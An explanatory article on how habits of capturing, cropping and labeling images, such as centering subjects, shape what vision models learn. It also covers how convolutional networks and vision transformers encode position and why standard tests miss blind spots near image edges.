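# How the way images are captured shapes what vision models learn and what safety audits miss

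## What a capture convention is and how it can reach a model

Computer vision models learn to recognize things from large collections of images. People take, crop and file those images in habitual ways, such as placing the subject in the middle of the frame, and a model can learn these habits along with the content. This causes no visible problems as long as the model is given images that follow the same habits.

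Suppose a park service wants to count deer with a camera strapped to a tree. It buys a detector, a program that draws a box around each animal in an image and names the species. The detector was trained on photographs taken by people, usually with the animal near the middle, and it finds almost every deer in other photographs from the same collection. The tree camera fires when something moves, so many deer appear near the left or right edge of the frame, and the detector misses a good share of them. The training collection contained plenty of correctly labeled deer, but hardly any were at the edge.

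*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) notes that human photographers favor well-lit, sharp images with a centered subject, whereas camera traps, which are triggered by motion or heat, take pictures regardless of these qualities. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021), which describes a collection of camera-trap images, warns that the animal may not be centered or even sharp. The classifier that Beery and colleagues tested got 19 percent of images wrong from camera locations in its training data and 41 percent wrong from new ones.

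All the images in the comparison came from camera traps, so that result doesn't seem to be the park service's problem. When the researchers cropped the images to the animals, which put every animal in the same place in the frame, the error still rose from 8 percent at old locations to 20 percent at new ones. Position is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) attributes the gap to the backgrounds, vegetation and lighting of particular stations, which the model had associated with particular species.

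A capture convention is a regular habit in how people or machines record, frame, process or select data that is not part of what the data should show. The idea goes back to "capture bias", which Torralba and Efros described in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) as photographers' tendency to take pictures of objects in similar ways. They suspected that this bias might be similar across datasets, in which case comparing datasets would not reveal it. *Salient Object Detection* (2014), a survey of programs that pick out the most noticeable object in an image, identifies the most common kind of capture bias as center bias, the tendency of objects in datasets to lie near the middle of the image. "Capture convention" is the broader term because it also covers habits that enter after the picture is taken.

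### Five stages at which a convention can enter

Recording covers the exposure and everything the photographer or the equipment settles beforehand, such as the lens and where to stand. Photographer bias, people's tendency to put the subject near the middle, enters at this stage, as do less visible habits. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined about 40 million web images that still carried metadata about how the camera made them. Pictures with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the play.

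Selection comes next, when somebody decides which images to keep. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) says that dataset makers use search engines and existing collections because they are convenient, and inherit the conventions of those sources. Torralba and Efros compared cars cropped from five datasets. The most recognizable cars from Caltech-101, whose makers gathered images through Google and cleaned the collection by hand, were mostly side views. A simple classifier could identify which dataset a car came from 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

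Processing includes cropping, compression and resizing. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built an inspection model that flags a product as defective when its image differs enough from images of sound products. When they switched to a better resizing method, which smooths the transitions between pixels, the share of defects the model missed rose from 4 to 26 percent. The old method had left fine pixel-level detail in every image, and the model had counted that detail as part of the difference. Without it, the difference scores all fell, and many defective products were no longer flagged. Adding a blurring step before the model reversed most of the increase in missed defects.

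The training method can strengthen a capture convention already present in the images. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn from unlabeled images by cutting two random pieces out of each image and training a network to treat the pieces as alike. Kauffmann and colleagues found that, on pictures of fish, the resulting models responded to people and hardly at all to the fish. They attribute this to the cropping, since a person in the center of the image is enough to match the two pieces. On a balanced set of fish pictures that all contained people, accuracy dropped from 82.2 to 78.6 percent for SimCLR and from 83.1 to 75.6 percent for Barlow Twins. A network trained with labels lost only two percentage points.

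Testing can hide what a model has learned, although it does not add to it. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labeled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. *Corner Cases* (2025) explains that testers usually resize each photograph and keep only the central part, which suits a dataset whose objects lie in the middle. The paper cites Taesiri and colleagues, who also found strong center bias in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, two datasets that researchers use to test classifiers on unfamiliar images.

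### Label errors and missing groups

Two other faults in training data, label errors and under-representation, can look similar in a model's outputs. In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) photographed everyday objects under controlled light and tested ImageNet-trained models on the pictures. Most models called cups "mugs" and laptops "notebooks", because ImageNet's labels use these words inconsistently. This is a label error, since the fault is in the labels rather than the pictures. Most of the models also did badly on phones. This is under-representation, since most of ImageNet's pictures predate 2009 and few show modern phones.

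Relabeling fixes the problem with the cups, and newer pictures fix the problem with the phones, but neither changes a capture convention. If someone adds ten thousand pictures of modern phones, all centered in the frame, the dataset's center bias stays as strong as before. One could call "objects near the edge" an under-represented group, but counting classes or demographic groups won't reveal it, because the group is defined by how people took the pictures rather than what they show.

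### From image to prediction

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the grid, and each filter gives a high value wherever its pattern, such as a vertical edge, occurs. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last step converts the result into a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the numbers in the filters until the scores fit the labels of the training images.

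A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that includes information about the patch's position. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every list with information from the others. An additional list, the class token, doesn't correspond to any patch but collects information from the whole image, and the model uses it to make its prediction.

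Either kind of network can serve as an encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into a representation. The representation, or embedding, is again a list of numbers, often several hundred, which the rest of the model uses to make predictions. Developers commonly train a large encoder once, freeze it, and attach small classifiers to it for different purposes. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, point out that freezing an encoder preserves its irregularities along with everything else it has learned. A convention in one encoder can therefore reach systems whose developers never saw the images it was trained on.

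A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on frozen representations to test whether they contain some piece of information, such as whether the object was to the left or right. The probe only multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. If it clearly beats chance on new images, the representation contains the information. If it does no better than chance, the information is either absent or in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

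### Shortcuts, distribution shifts and blind spots

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. Judging by shape, counting white pixels (moons are smaller) or going by location would each have solved the original task, so no test with images from the same source can distinguish between these rules.

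The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines spurious correlations and shortcuts formally. Let c(f, y) be the strength of the correlation, from 0 to 1, between an input feature f and the target y that the model should predict. The correlation is spurious if f is not relevant to the task as its designers intend it, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from sampling, as when only the waterbird photographs in a dataset happen to have a photographer's signature.

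A strict reading of the definition leaves out some of the harm a capture convention can do. If photographers center both cats and dogs, position doesn't help distinguish them, and c is zero. A classifier may still fail on a cat in the corner, because its training never required it to recognize one there. For a detector, the same habit does create a shortcut, because the detector has to locate objects, and they are mostly in the middle of its training images.

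In both cases, the problem appears when there is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The park service caused one when it moved its detector from people's photographs to the tree. The result may be a blind spot, a condition in which a model performs markedly worse and which the usual test does not reveal. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blind spot of a classifier f on a dataset D as a set of images Ψ within D that share a feature humans can understand and for which p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D∖Ψ), where p measures performance.

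Such sets are easy to miss in an average score. If a test has 1,000 deer, 40 of them near the edge, a detector that finds 20 of those 40 and 922 of the other 960 still scores 94 percent. If the test has no deer near the edge, D contains no such set Ψ, and no search through the test images can reveal the weakness.

### Encoded, used, harmful

A capture convention can matter in three ways, each of which can be true without the next. The model's representation may encode the convention. The model may use it in its predictions, so that a prediction would change if only this property of the image changed. That use may also do harm under realistic conditions.

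A hypothetical shop sorts product photographs into cups and bowls. Its photographer works in a booth and always sets cups a little to the left and bowls a little to the right. A linear probe on the shop's encoder tells left from right almost perfectly, so the encoder records position. To find out whether their classifier uses position, the engineers run a counterfactual test, which changes one property and holds the rest fixed. They take 100 photographs of cups that the classifier sorts correctly and move each cup to the right. If all 100 answers stay the same, the classifier does not use position. If 15 answers change to "bowl", it does, but this does no harm while all the photographs come from the booth, where cups are always on the left. If the shop then starts to accept customers' photographs, in which half the cups sit on the right, it can expect seven or eight additional mistakes for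 every hundred cups.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining models' inner workings, notes that a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this in a vision transformer that counted black shapes on a grid. They copied the internal numbers for a patch from a run on one image into a run on another and checked whether the count changed. In the final layers, probes recovered the correct count from the patches containing objects more than 90 percent of the time, but swapping those patches did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, yet a swap could change a count of one to two. This was a single model tested on artificial images, so the result doesn't show how common the mismatch is, but it does show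 that a probe's accuracy, high or low, cannot establish whether a model uses the information.

Showing that a model uses a property requires an intervention, either on the image, as in the shop, or on the representation. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers deleted a property from a representation and measured how the model's behavior changed. Because any deletion may do some damage, they also deleted an equal amount of randomly chosen information as a control. They concluded that a probe's accuracy does not track how much a property matters to the task.

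Whether a model's use of a convention causes harm depends on how stable the correlation is, according to Stojnić and colleagues. It also depends on the task, so a convention can be useful information. In the survey's example of waterbirds and landbirds, the background is a spurious cue for classifying birds by anatomy but the relevant feature for classifying them by habitat, in which case anatomy becomes the spurious cue. People rely on such regularities too. Geirhos and colleagues note that human observers react faster to an object in its expected surroundings, though the absence of those surroundings affects them much less than it affects models. If a camera will hang over the same door for years and everyone enters from the left, position is a useful cue for its detector. Stojnić and colleagues also found that encoders more sensitive to compression traces were better at telling generated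 images from photographs.

This complicates the choice of where to intervene. Kauffmann and colleagues argue for correcting the encoder, because otherwise the developers of every system built on it must repeat the repair. Their argument is persuasive when no application needs the information that the correction removes. But some applications need information about position or compression, and removing it from the encoder removes it for them too. Correcting only the cup classifier leaves that information available to other applications.

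## How photographers and software put the subject in the middle

Photographer bias puts subjects in the middle of pictures, and viewers also tend to look there. Researchers call the viewers' tendency center bias too, and measure it by tracking eye movements. Eye movements are a poor guide to what photographers do, because a viewer whose eyes land on a centered dog may be looking at the dog or at the middle of the picture.

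In 2009, Tseng and colleagues tried to separate photographers' tendency to center the subject from viewers' tendency to look at the center. *On the Distribution of Salient Objects in Web Images* (Schauerte and Stiefelhagen, 2015) describes how five people who did not know the study's purpose rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly the interesting things leaned toward the center. Viewers' center bias correlated strongly with these ratings. It also depended on how viewers behaved in the first moments of a scene, perhaps because they had learned to expect the subject in the middle. The ratings recorded a general impression rather than the objects' positions.

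Photographer bias can't fully explain where people look. *Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of Its Position on the Display* (2025) cites work by Tatler in which viewers favored the center whether a picture's visual features lay in the middle or toward the edges. The 2025 study tested whether people look at the middle of a picture even when the picture is off-center on the screen. Twenty students viewed 360 photographs on a large monitor. Before each one, they looked at a marker in one of nine places, and the photograph then appeared to its left or right. Their first eye movement often fell short. After the second, where they looked varied widely, but the average position was less than half a degree to the side of the middle of the photograph, which was 13.7 degrees wide. Because these were ordinary photographs, their subjects probably lay near the middle too, so the result doesn't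 separate the attraction of the subject from that of the frame. Measuring photographer bias requires starting from the positions of the objects.

### Subjects in web photographs

Schauerte and Stiefelhagen measured the position of the most noticeable object in 1,000 photographs from the web, using outlines drawn by other researchers. They computed each object's centroid, the average position of its pixels, as a fraction of the image's width and height. The average centroid was at (0.502, 0.502), where (0.5, 0.5) is the exact middle.

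The spread of the centroids is better evidence of centring than their average, which would be the same if objects were scattered evenly over the frame. The variances were 0.0223 horizontally and 0.0214 vertically, so the standard deviation was about 0.15 in each direction, compared with 0.29 for evenly scattered centroids.

The researchers then looked separately at the direction and distance of each object from the middle. All directions were about equally common. The distances followed a half-Gaussian distribution, the right half of a bell curve, so short distances were the most common and longer ones were steadily rarer. The fit for distance only just passed the statistical test, and fewer than 30 objects, probably ones that the image border had cut off, deviated visibly from the curve. If the curve is right, about two-thirds of the objects have their centroid inside an oval that covers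 14 percent of the frame.

This pattern differs from what one might expect from the "rule of thirds", which advises photographers to divide the frame into thirds and place the subject along the dividing lines. Jiang and colleagues cited the rule to justify a program that favors objects near the center. The directions don't cluster along the diagonals, as they would if photographers mostly used the four points where the lines cross.

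The 1,000 photographs come from a larger collection that Liu and colleagues assembled. The researchers gathered more than 60,000 images, mostly from image forums and search engines, and kept only those with a distinct foreground object. The measurements may therefore overstate how centered subjects are in web photographs generally.

In a collection where most subjects are centered, a program can become more accurate by favoring the middle of the image, without learning anything. Schauerte and Stiefelhagen added a fixed preference for the middle to two programs that find the most noticeable object by its contrast with the surroundings. Most measures of accuracy improved by roughly 5 percent. One of the programs already favored the middle, although its makers had not mentioned it. The researchers also built a version without that preference for surveillance cameras and robots, whose subjects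 are not necessarily centered.

### A center score for ImageNet classes

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper compare the classes of ImageNet by means of bounding boxes, the rectangles that annotators draw around objects. They define a center score for each class:

C_c = (1/M) (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − ‖I_{i,c} − O_{i,j,c}‖_∞)

Here c is the class, M is the number of images in it, and N is the number of objects in an image. I is the center of image i, and O is the center of the box around object j in that image. The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances between the two centers. Subtracting this distance from 1 gives more central objects higher scores. The paper doesn't state the unit of distance, but it is reasonable to read it as a fraction of the image's width or height, because the paper's map of object centers uses relative positions.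 Scores for a single object would then range from 0.5, if its center is on the image's border, to 1, if it is at the image's center.

In a photograph 500 pixels wide and 400 high, the center is at (250, 200). If the box around a dog runs from 250 to 450 horizontally and from 120 to 320 vertically, the box's center is at (350, 220). The dog is then 100 pixels off center horizontally, or 0.20 of the width, and 20 pixels off vertically, or 0.05 of the height. The score is 1 minus the larger of these fractions, 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. If the picture contained a second dog with a score of 0.96, the two would average 0.88. For comparison, objects whose centers were equally likely to be anywhere in the frame would average about 0.67.

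The size score is the area of the box divided by the area of the image, averaged over the class in the same way. The first dog's box covers 200 × 200 pixels of a 500 × 400 image, so its size score is 0.20.

*Corner Cases* reports that most ImageNet classes are highly centered and that objects fill about half of the image on average. "Toyshop" has the highest center and size scores, presumably because the shop fills the picture. "Volleyball" is the least centered class, and "balance beam" has the smallest objects.

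One class leads on both scores because the scores are related. The center of an object that lies entirely within the frame can't be closer to the border than half the object's width or height. Suppose a square box covers half of a square photograph. Each side of the box is 0.71 times the side of the image, so its center can be at most 0.15 from the middle, and its center score is at least 0.85 wherever the photographer aimed. For classes with large objects, a high center score may therefore reflect how closely photographers framed the subject more than where they placed it. Either way, a model trained on these photographs gets few examples of small, complete objects near the edge.

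The researchers also mapped the object centers in ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 photographs that developers use for testing. Most centers lie around the middle, some lie along the horizontal and vertical lines through it, and very few are in the corners. The map distinguishes a dog halfway up the right-hand edge from one in the corner, but both get the same score because the score uses only the larger of the two distances.

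The figure of one half for object size is higher than the one in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which reports that in the average class the object occupies 35.8 percent of the image, compared with 24.1 percent in PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with 20 classes. Both ImageNet figures are based on annotators' boxes, so the difference may come from the averaging. Averaging within each image first gives a photograph of one large dog more weight than counting every dog equally does. Whichever figure is closer, objects in ImageNet take up a large share of the image.

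ImageNet's center bias probably came from the photographers and perhaps from the search engines' ranking, since the dataset's makers did not ask for centered subjects. They searched for the class names on several image search engines, in English and in translation, and paid workers to confirm that each picture contained the object. They encouraged the workers to accept pictures regardless of clutter, the number of objects or whether the object was partly hidden.

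The same team chose images differently for its detection dataset, in which a program has to find every object of 200 kinds. When it reused validation and test pictures from the earlier collection, it discarded those in which the object filled more than half of the image, because they were unlikely to contain anything else of interest. It also searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for whole scenes, with queries such as "kitchenette". In the resulting dataset, objects in the 20 classes that correspond to PASCAL VOC's fill an average of 20.3 percent of the image.

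### Busier scenes and more labels

Centering also appears in detection datasets, which contain more objects per picture than ImageNet. The best known is COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators outlined objects of 80 kinds. Szabó and Horváth (2023), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, plotted the objects' centers and boxes, and both concentrate in the middle of the image and thin out toward the edges. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) compares such maps across datasets and shows that objects in PASCAL VOC and ImageNet are more centered than those in COCO and in the training images of Open Images, a large collection with about 8 boxes per picture.

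In *LVIS*, Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) found some center bias in all four datasets they mapped. Objects were spread most evenly in ADE20K, in which a single expert labeled nearly every pixel of 25,000 images. Their own dataset, LVIS, ranked second, followed by COCO and Open Images.

LVIS is the most instructive of the four because it relabels COCO's own photographs. Gupta and colleagues showed each picture to one annotator after another. Each annotator saw the objects already marked and had to name an object of another kind or skip the picture. The search ended after three skips. Annotators noticed the obvious objects first and incidental ones later. The labeled objects are spread more widely across the frame than COCO's, even though the photographers' framing is the same.

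A map of object centers therefore depends on the labels as well as the photographs. Open Images fits this explanation. In version 4, the validation and test pictures had about 5 boxes each, compared with 8.4 in the training pictures, and their objects were more centered. A developer who tested on them would have had even fewer objects near the edge than in the training pictures. The next version had 7.5 boxes per test picture.

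*Smelly, dense, and spreaded* (2025) reports that newer datasets have reduced the center bias but not removed it. The paper introduces a dataset of artworks labeled for smell-related objects, which are spread much more evenly across the image than objects in other datasets. Painters may compose differently from photographers, but the annotators also marked many objects in each picture, which could also spread the labels out. The comparison doesn't separate these two possible causes.

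The clustering also appears in pictures that no one composed around a subject. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) found it in COCO, in the indoor scenes of SUN RGB-D, and in the drone pictures of VisDrone. The paper attributes it to how people position the camera.

### What center cropping removes

Software adds to this emphasis on the middle of the picture when developers prepare photographs for a model. An image classifier usually needs square images of a fixed size. For testing, developers commonly shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and then keep only the central 224-by-224-pixel square.

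The photograph of the dog, originally 500 by 400 pixels, shrinks to 320 by 256. The central square keeps 70 percent of the photograph's width and 87.5 percent of its height, or about 61 percent of its area. The dog's box now runs horizontally from pixel 160 to pixel 288, but the square ends at 272, so an eighth of the box is cut off. A ball in the leftmost 15 percent of the picture would be lost completely. If "ball" were the correct label, the test would count an error against the classifier even though the crop had removed the ball.

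Center cropping does no harm when the subject is centered, and even makes the subject larger relative to the image. But a good score after center cropping is not evidence that a model handles objects near the edge well.

Taesiri and colleagues also used cropping to find the center bias in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. According to *Corner Cases*, they enlarged each test picture to several sizes, divided it into patches, and cropped around each patch. A classifier was most accurate on the crops from the center. The classifier's own bias toward certain positions is unlikely to explain this, because every crop fills its whole input. If the objects had been in the corners of the pictures, the corner crops would have moved them to the middle of the input.

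In training, developers more often crop at random. Each time the program uses a photograph, it cuts out a different piece, which gives the model more variety. This can only partly undo the photographers' centering. A crop is no larger than the original photograph, so if it contains the whole subject, the subject fills at least as much of the frame as before. Cropping a picture of a large, centered dog can produce a larger dog or part of a dog at the edge, but not a small, complete dog in the corner.

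### Cropped subjects in generated images

Image generators make the effect of cropping visible because they reproduce the kind of pictures they were trained on. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a text-to-image generator from Stability AI. Its predecessors, earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, often cut off part of the subject, such as a cat's head.

The researchers traced this to how the training images were prepared. A program handles images in batches, and all images in a batch must be the same size, so it resizes each photograph until the shorter side fits and crops the longer side at random. Suppose a photograph is 768 pixels wide and 512 high, with a car 400 pixels long exactly in the middle. The program keeps a 512-pixel square that starts anywhere from 0 to 256 pixels from the left. The car extends from 184 to 584, so a square that starts before 72 cuts off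 its right end and one that starts after 184 cuts off its left end. About 56 percent of the crops show an incomplete car, although the photographer captured the whole car.

SDXL's developers still cropped training images at random, but with each image they gave the network two numbers, c_top and c_left, for the pixels removed from the top and left. If the square starts 200 pixels from the left edge of the car photograph, these are 0 and 200. The network could thus learn which kinds of picture go with which numbers. To generate a picture, the developers set both numbers to 0, and the subject usually came out centered. Podell and colleagues write that they chose 0 because, in their experience, large datasets are on average centered on objects.

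The coordinates (0, 0) don't necessarily mean that a picture is uncropped, since the leftmost square of the car photograph has the same coordinates. But SDXL also receives each image's original height and width. In the last stage of training, its developers also grouped photographs by shape, so there was usually little left to crop. Because the effects of cropping were tied to a separate input, the developers could turn them off, and the generated pictures then centered their subjects as photographers do.

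In *Penalizing Boundary Activation for Object Completeness in Diffusion Models*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation directly. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate pictures of 1,200 kinds of object, and human judges found the object incomplete in 45.7 percent of the pictures. Prompting for "a complete" object lowered the rate only to 43.2 percent, and prompting for it "in the middle" lowered it only to 44.3 percent. In a sample of 1,200 images from datasets used to train such generators, only 4 percent of the objects were incomplete.

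They then trained the model further on 10,000 images, once with random cropping and once without. The share of incomplete objects rose with cropping and fell without it. The effect was the same for kinds of object that were in the 10,000 images and kinds that weren't, so the content of the images is unlikely to be the cause. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with the training sample, because the two runs differed only in the cropping.

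SDXL still produced incomplete objects in 18 percent of cases. Xu and colleagues also found that it sometimes forced objects into the center. When a prompt included two things, such as a guitar and its player, they could end up tangled together in the middle of the picture.

Their remedy needs no further training. A generator of this type starts from random noise and removes it in steps, and the general layout emerges early. In the first 5 of 50 steps, their method reduces the model's response to the named object near the borders, which pushes the object inward. The share of incomplete objects fell from 45.7 to 17.3 percent for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from about 18 to 7 percent for SDXL. Because the method avoids cut-off objects by keeping them away from the edge, it repairs the damage from one convention by strengthening another, the centering of subjects. If developers use the generated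 pictures to train other models, the training data would contain even fewer objects near the edges.

The generators in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and the rates may not hold for current ones. Evidence on a newer generator, Qwen-Image, concerns where objects go rather than whether they are complete. In *HiddenObjects*, Schouten, Siglidis and colleagues (2026) started with 27,000 photographs of scenes and used the generator to try inserting an object at each of 1,004 positions and sizes, spread evenly over the image. A detector then checked whether the object had appeared. In a sample of 450 positions, people's judgments of where the object could plausibly go matched the detector's results 87 percent of the time.

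The successful positions were spread more evenly than the objects in COCO, PASCAL VOC or ImageNet's detection set, but they still showed some of the photographers' habit of centering the subject. A bench could stand anywhere on the ground, yet the successful positions for benches clustered at the bottom center. Schouten and colleagues attribute such patterns to the web images used to train the generator and to the detector's training data. The background photographs may also have contributed, because someone had framed each scene and the open ground where a bench fits may often have been in the middle.

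## How a network can know where in the image something is

A network trained on centered photographs can learn to treat the middle of an image differently only if it can distinguish the middle from the edge. A convolutional network doesn't obviously have a way to do this, because it applies the same filters across the whole image. If a deer moves to the right, the filters' responses to it should move with it and otherwise stay the same. Many classifiers then apply global pooling, which reduces each filter's grid of responses to a single number, such as the average or the maximum. Researchers commonly assumed that this removed any trace of where the deer was.

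Convolutional networks get information about position from the image border, and vision transformers get it mainly from numbers that their designers supply to mark position. Both can also get it from the photograph itself, because lenses and photographers leave traces that differ between the middle and the edge.

### Zero padding

A filter three pixels wide needs a neighbor on each side of every pixel, but the outermost pixels have a neighbor on only one side. The usual solution is zero padding, where each layer surrounds its input with zeros so that its output can be the same size.

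Take a row of seven pixels, all with the value 1, and a filter with the weights (1, 1, 1), which adds each pixel to its two neighbors. Three layers of this filter give the following values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Layer 3 | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 22 | 13 |

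At position 1, the first layer computes 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, while every position with two real neighbors gets 3. In the second layer, the difference reaches position 2, which gets 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 instead of 9. After the third layer, the middle has a value that no other position has. The input was blank and the filter was untrained, so the padding accounts for all these differences.

This filter gives positions 1 and 7 the same value, so it measures distance from the nearer end but doesn't distinguish left from right. The filter (0, 1, 1), which adds each pixel to its right-hand neighbor, gives 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and marks only the right end. A network with both kinds of filter can compute both the side and the distance.

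Each layer carries the border's effect one position further inward. After three layers, 218 positions in a row of 224 pixels would still have the same value. Real networks have more layers and usually shrink the grid between them, so a step in a late layer covers many pixels of the original image. The area that can influence a single value, called its receptive field, is often larger than the whole image, and the border can then affect every position.

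### How convolutional networks exploit the border

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, built a toy task to test whether a network would use position when it didn't need to. Each image was a black square with a red block and a green block, and the network had to identify which block was on the left. In the 2,000 training images, pairs with red on the left were near the top and pairs with green on the left were near the bottom, so the network could use height as a shortcut. They then tested a four-layer network with global pooling on images with the same arrangement and on images with the heights swapped.

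| Border handling | Accuracy, heights as in training (%) | Accuracy, heights swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Zero padding | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| Circular padding | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Full convolution | 89.7 | 89.7 |

With zero padding, the network scored far below the 50 percent expected from guessing on the swapped images. It had learned to answer mostly by height. Without any padding, it relied on height almost completely, so removing the padding did not solve the problem.

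This result is possible because some filter responses fall outside the image. The row of seven ones doesn't explain it, because the padding and a black background both consist of zeros, so the network can't distinguish them. The filter (0, 0, 1) gives each position the value of its right-hand neighbor, which moves everything one step to the left. If the only bright pixel is at position 7, the response appears at position 6, and max pooling over the row gives 1. If the bright pixel is at position 1, the response would belong at position 0, which doesn't exist, so max pooling gives 0. Kayhan and van Gemert showed that one layer with a single 5-by-5 filter is enough to tell perfectly whether a picture is at the top left or the bottom right.

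Circular padding treats the row as a loop, so the lost response reappears at position 7. Full convolution adds enough zeros to extend the output past the image and include position 0. Both make the pooled maximum independent of the object's position, so the two columns of the table agree. Circular padding scores lower, which the researchers attribute to content brought in from the opposite side of the image.

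One experiment tested how far from the image border a network can still detect location. It placed small ImageNet photographs at the top left or bottom right of a black square, then added more and more black around the square. Three versions of each network had to distinguish the two locations: one with fixed random filters, one with fixed filters trained on ImageNet, and one trained for the location task itself. Random filters worked only fairly close to the border, ImageNet-trained filters worked further away, and the networks trained for the task worked furthest away. ResNet-18, a medium-sized network, could still distinguish the locations 128 pixels from the border. That distance is enough to cover a standard 224-pixel input, where no pixel is more than 112 pixels from a border.

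Another way to look for position is to read it out of a trained network. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) froze two ImageNet classifiers and trained a small module to turn their internal responses into a map that brightens steadily from left to right. The correct map was the same for every photograph, so the module could not use the picture's content to work it out. They scored the maps by rank correlation, which is 1 when all the pixels are in the right order and 0 when there is no relation. The module scored about 0 from the photographs alone, 0.74 with the classifier VGG16 and 0.93 with ResNet-152. With the classifiers, it did at least as well on plain white images. In VGG16, the score rose from 0.10 for the earliest group of layers to 0.66 for the last, as one would expect if the effect of the border spreads inward layer by layer.

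Islam and colleagues also trained a small classifier with each of several kinds of padding. Zero padding gave a score of 0.41 and circular padding 0.30. Repeating the outermost pixels, mirroring the image at its edge and using no padding all gave scores between 0.20 and 0.22. Repeated or mirrored pixels continue the picture smoothly, so they hardly mark the border. Circular padding, however, often creates a sudden change where the left side of the picture meets the right.

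Networks without padding relied most on position in the toy task but contained the least position information here, because the two sets of experiments measure different things. The module uses the value at every location, so a visible contrast at the border helps it. The toy task uses only the pooled maximum, so its result depends on whether the border cuts off a response. A change in padding can therefore remove one source of position information and leave the other.

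Information about position can survive average pooling, even though an average doesn't depend on where in the grid the high values are. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) found that the information lies in which filters respond. If one filter responds mainly to things on the left and another mainly to things on the right, their two averages show which side the object was on. The researchers placed small pictures on a black grid and trained a network to name the cell each picture was in. It was right every time on grids of 9, 25 and 49 cells. When they shuffled the pooled numbers before the final layer, removing the link between each number and its filter, accuracy fell to 79, 38 and 21 percent. Accuracy at recognizing the object fell less, from 82 to 70 percent on the largest grid.

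These networks had learned to report location, which an ordinary classifier is not trained to do. But the researchers could also recover position from networks trained for classification and for segmentation, which means labeling every pixel. They identified filters tied to one region of the image, such as the left side. Interfering with these filters degraded a street-scene model's output in that region only, so the model was using them in its predictions.

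Position information can also help a network whose task has nothing to do with position. *Position, Padding and Predictions* trained networks to recognize small pictures placed at random on a large white background. On a grid of 13 by 13 cells, a network with zero padding was right 79.7 percent of the time, and one without padding was right 24.9 percent of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the fact that the unpadded network could not use the border to separate the picture from its background.

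### Position embeddings in vision transformers

A vision transformer's attention treats the patches of an image as an unordered collection, so without further information it could not distinguish a photograph from a copy with its patches shuffled. Designers therefore supply the position of each patch. Many models use absolute embeddings, in which the model learns a list of numbers for each place in the grid. It adds this list to the patch at that place before the first layer.

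Researchers have looked for the results of this addition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a much longer list of features. Only a few features are active at once, which often lets people say what each one responds to. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) described about 6,600 features by hand across three transformers. In the early layers of a transformer trained with labels, some features responded to a particular row, column or patch whatever the picture showed. These features became more diffuse in deeper layers, but together they covered the whole image. Kim and colleagues also traced the inputs to a fourth-layer feature that responds to the left side of an object. These inputs included position detectors from earlier layers and a part of the model's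 activity that the autoencoder had failed to capture.

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) reports about 20 position features among 3,840 in four models with absolute embeddings. In the model studied most closely, nearly all of these features covered a band of one or two neighboring rows or columns. A patch in the middle of the image therefore activates a middle-row feature and a middle-column feature, and a later layer could identify the center by combining the two.

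In that model, a linear probe identified which of 196 positions a patch came from with 99.7 percent accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 22.9 percent when the researchers set the position features to zero, but only to 99.1 percent when they removed the same number of random features. Some position information lies outside these features, because accuracy recovered to between 57 and 93 percent across the four models when the researchers added back what the autoencoder had missed.

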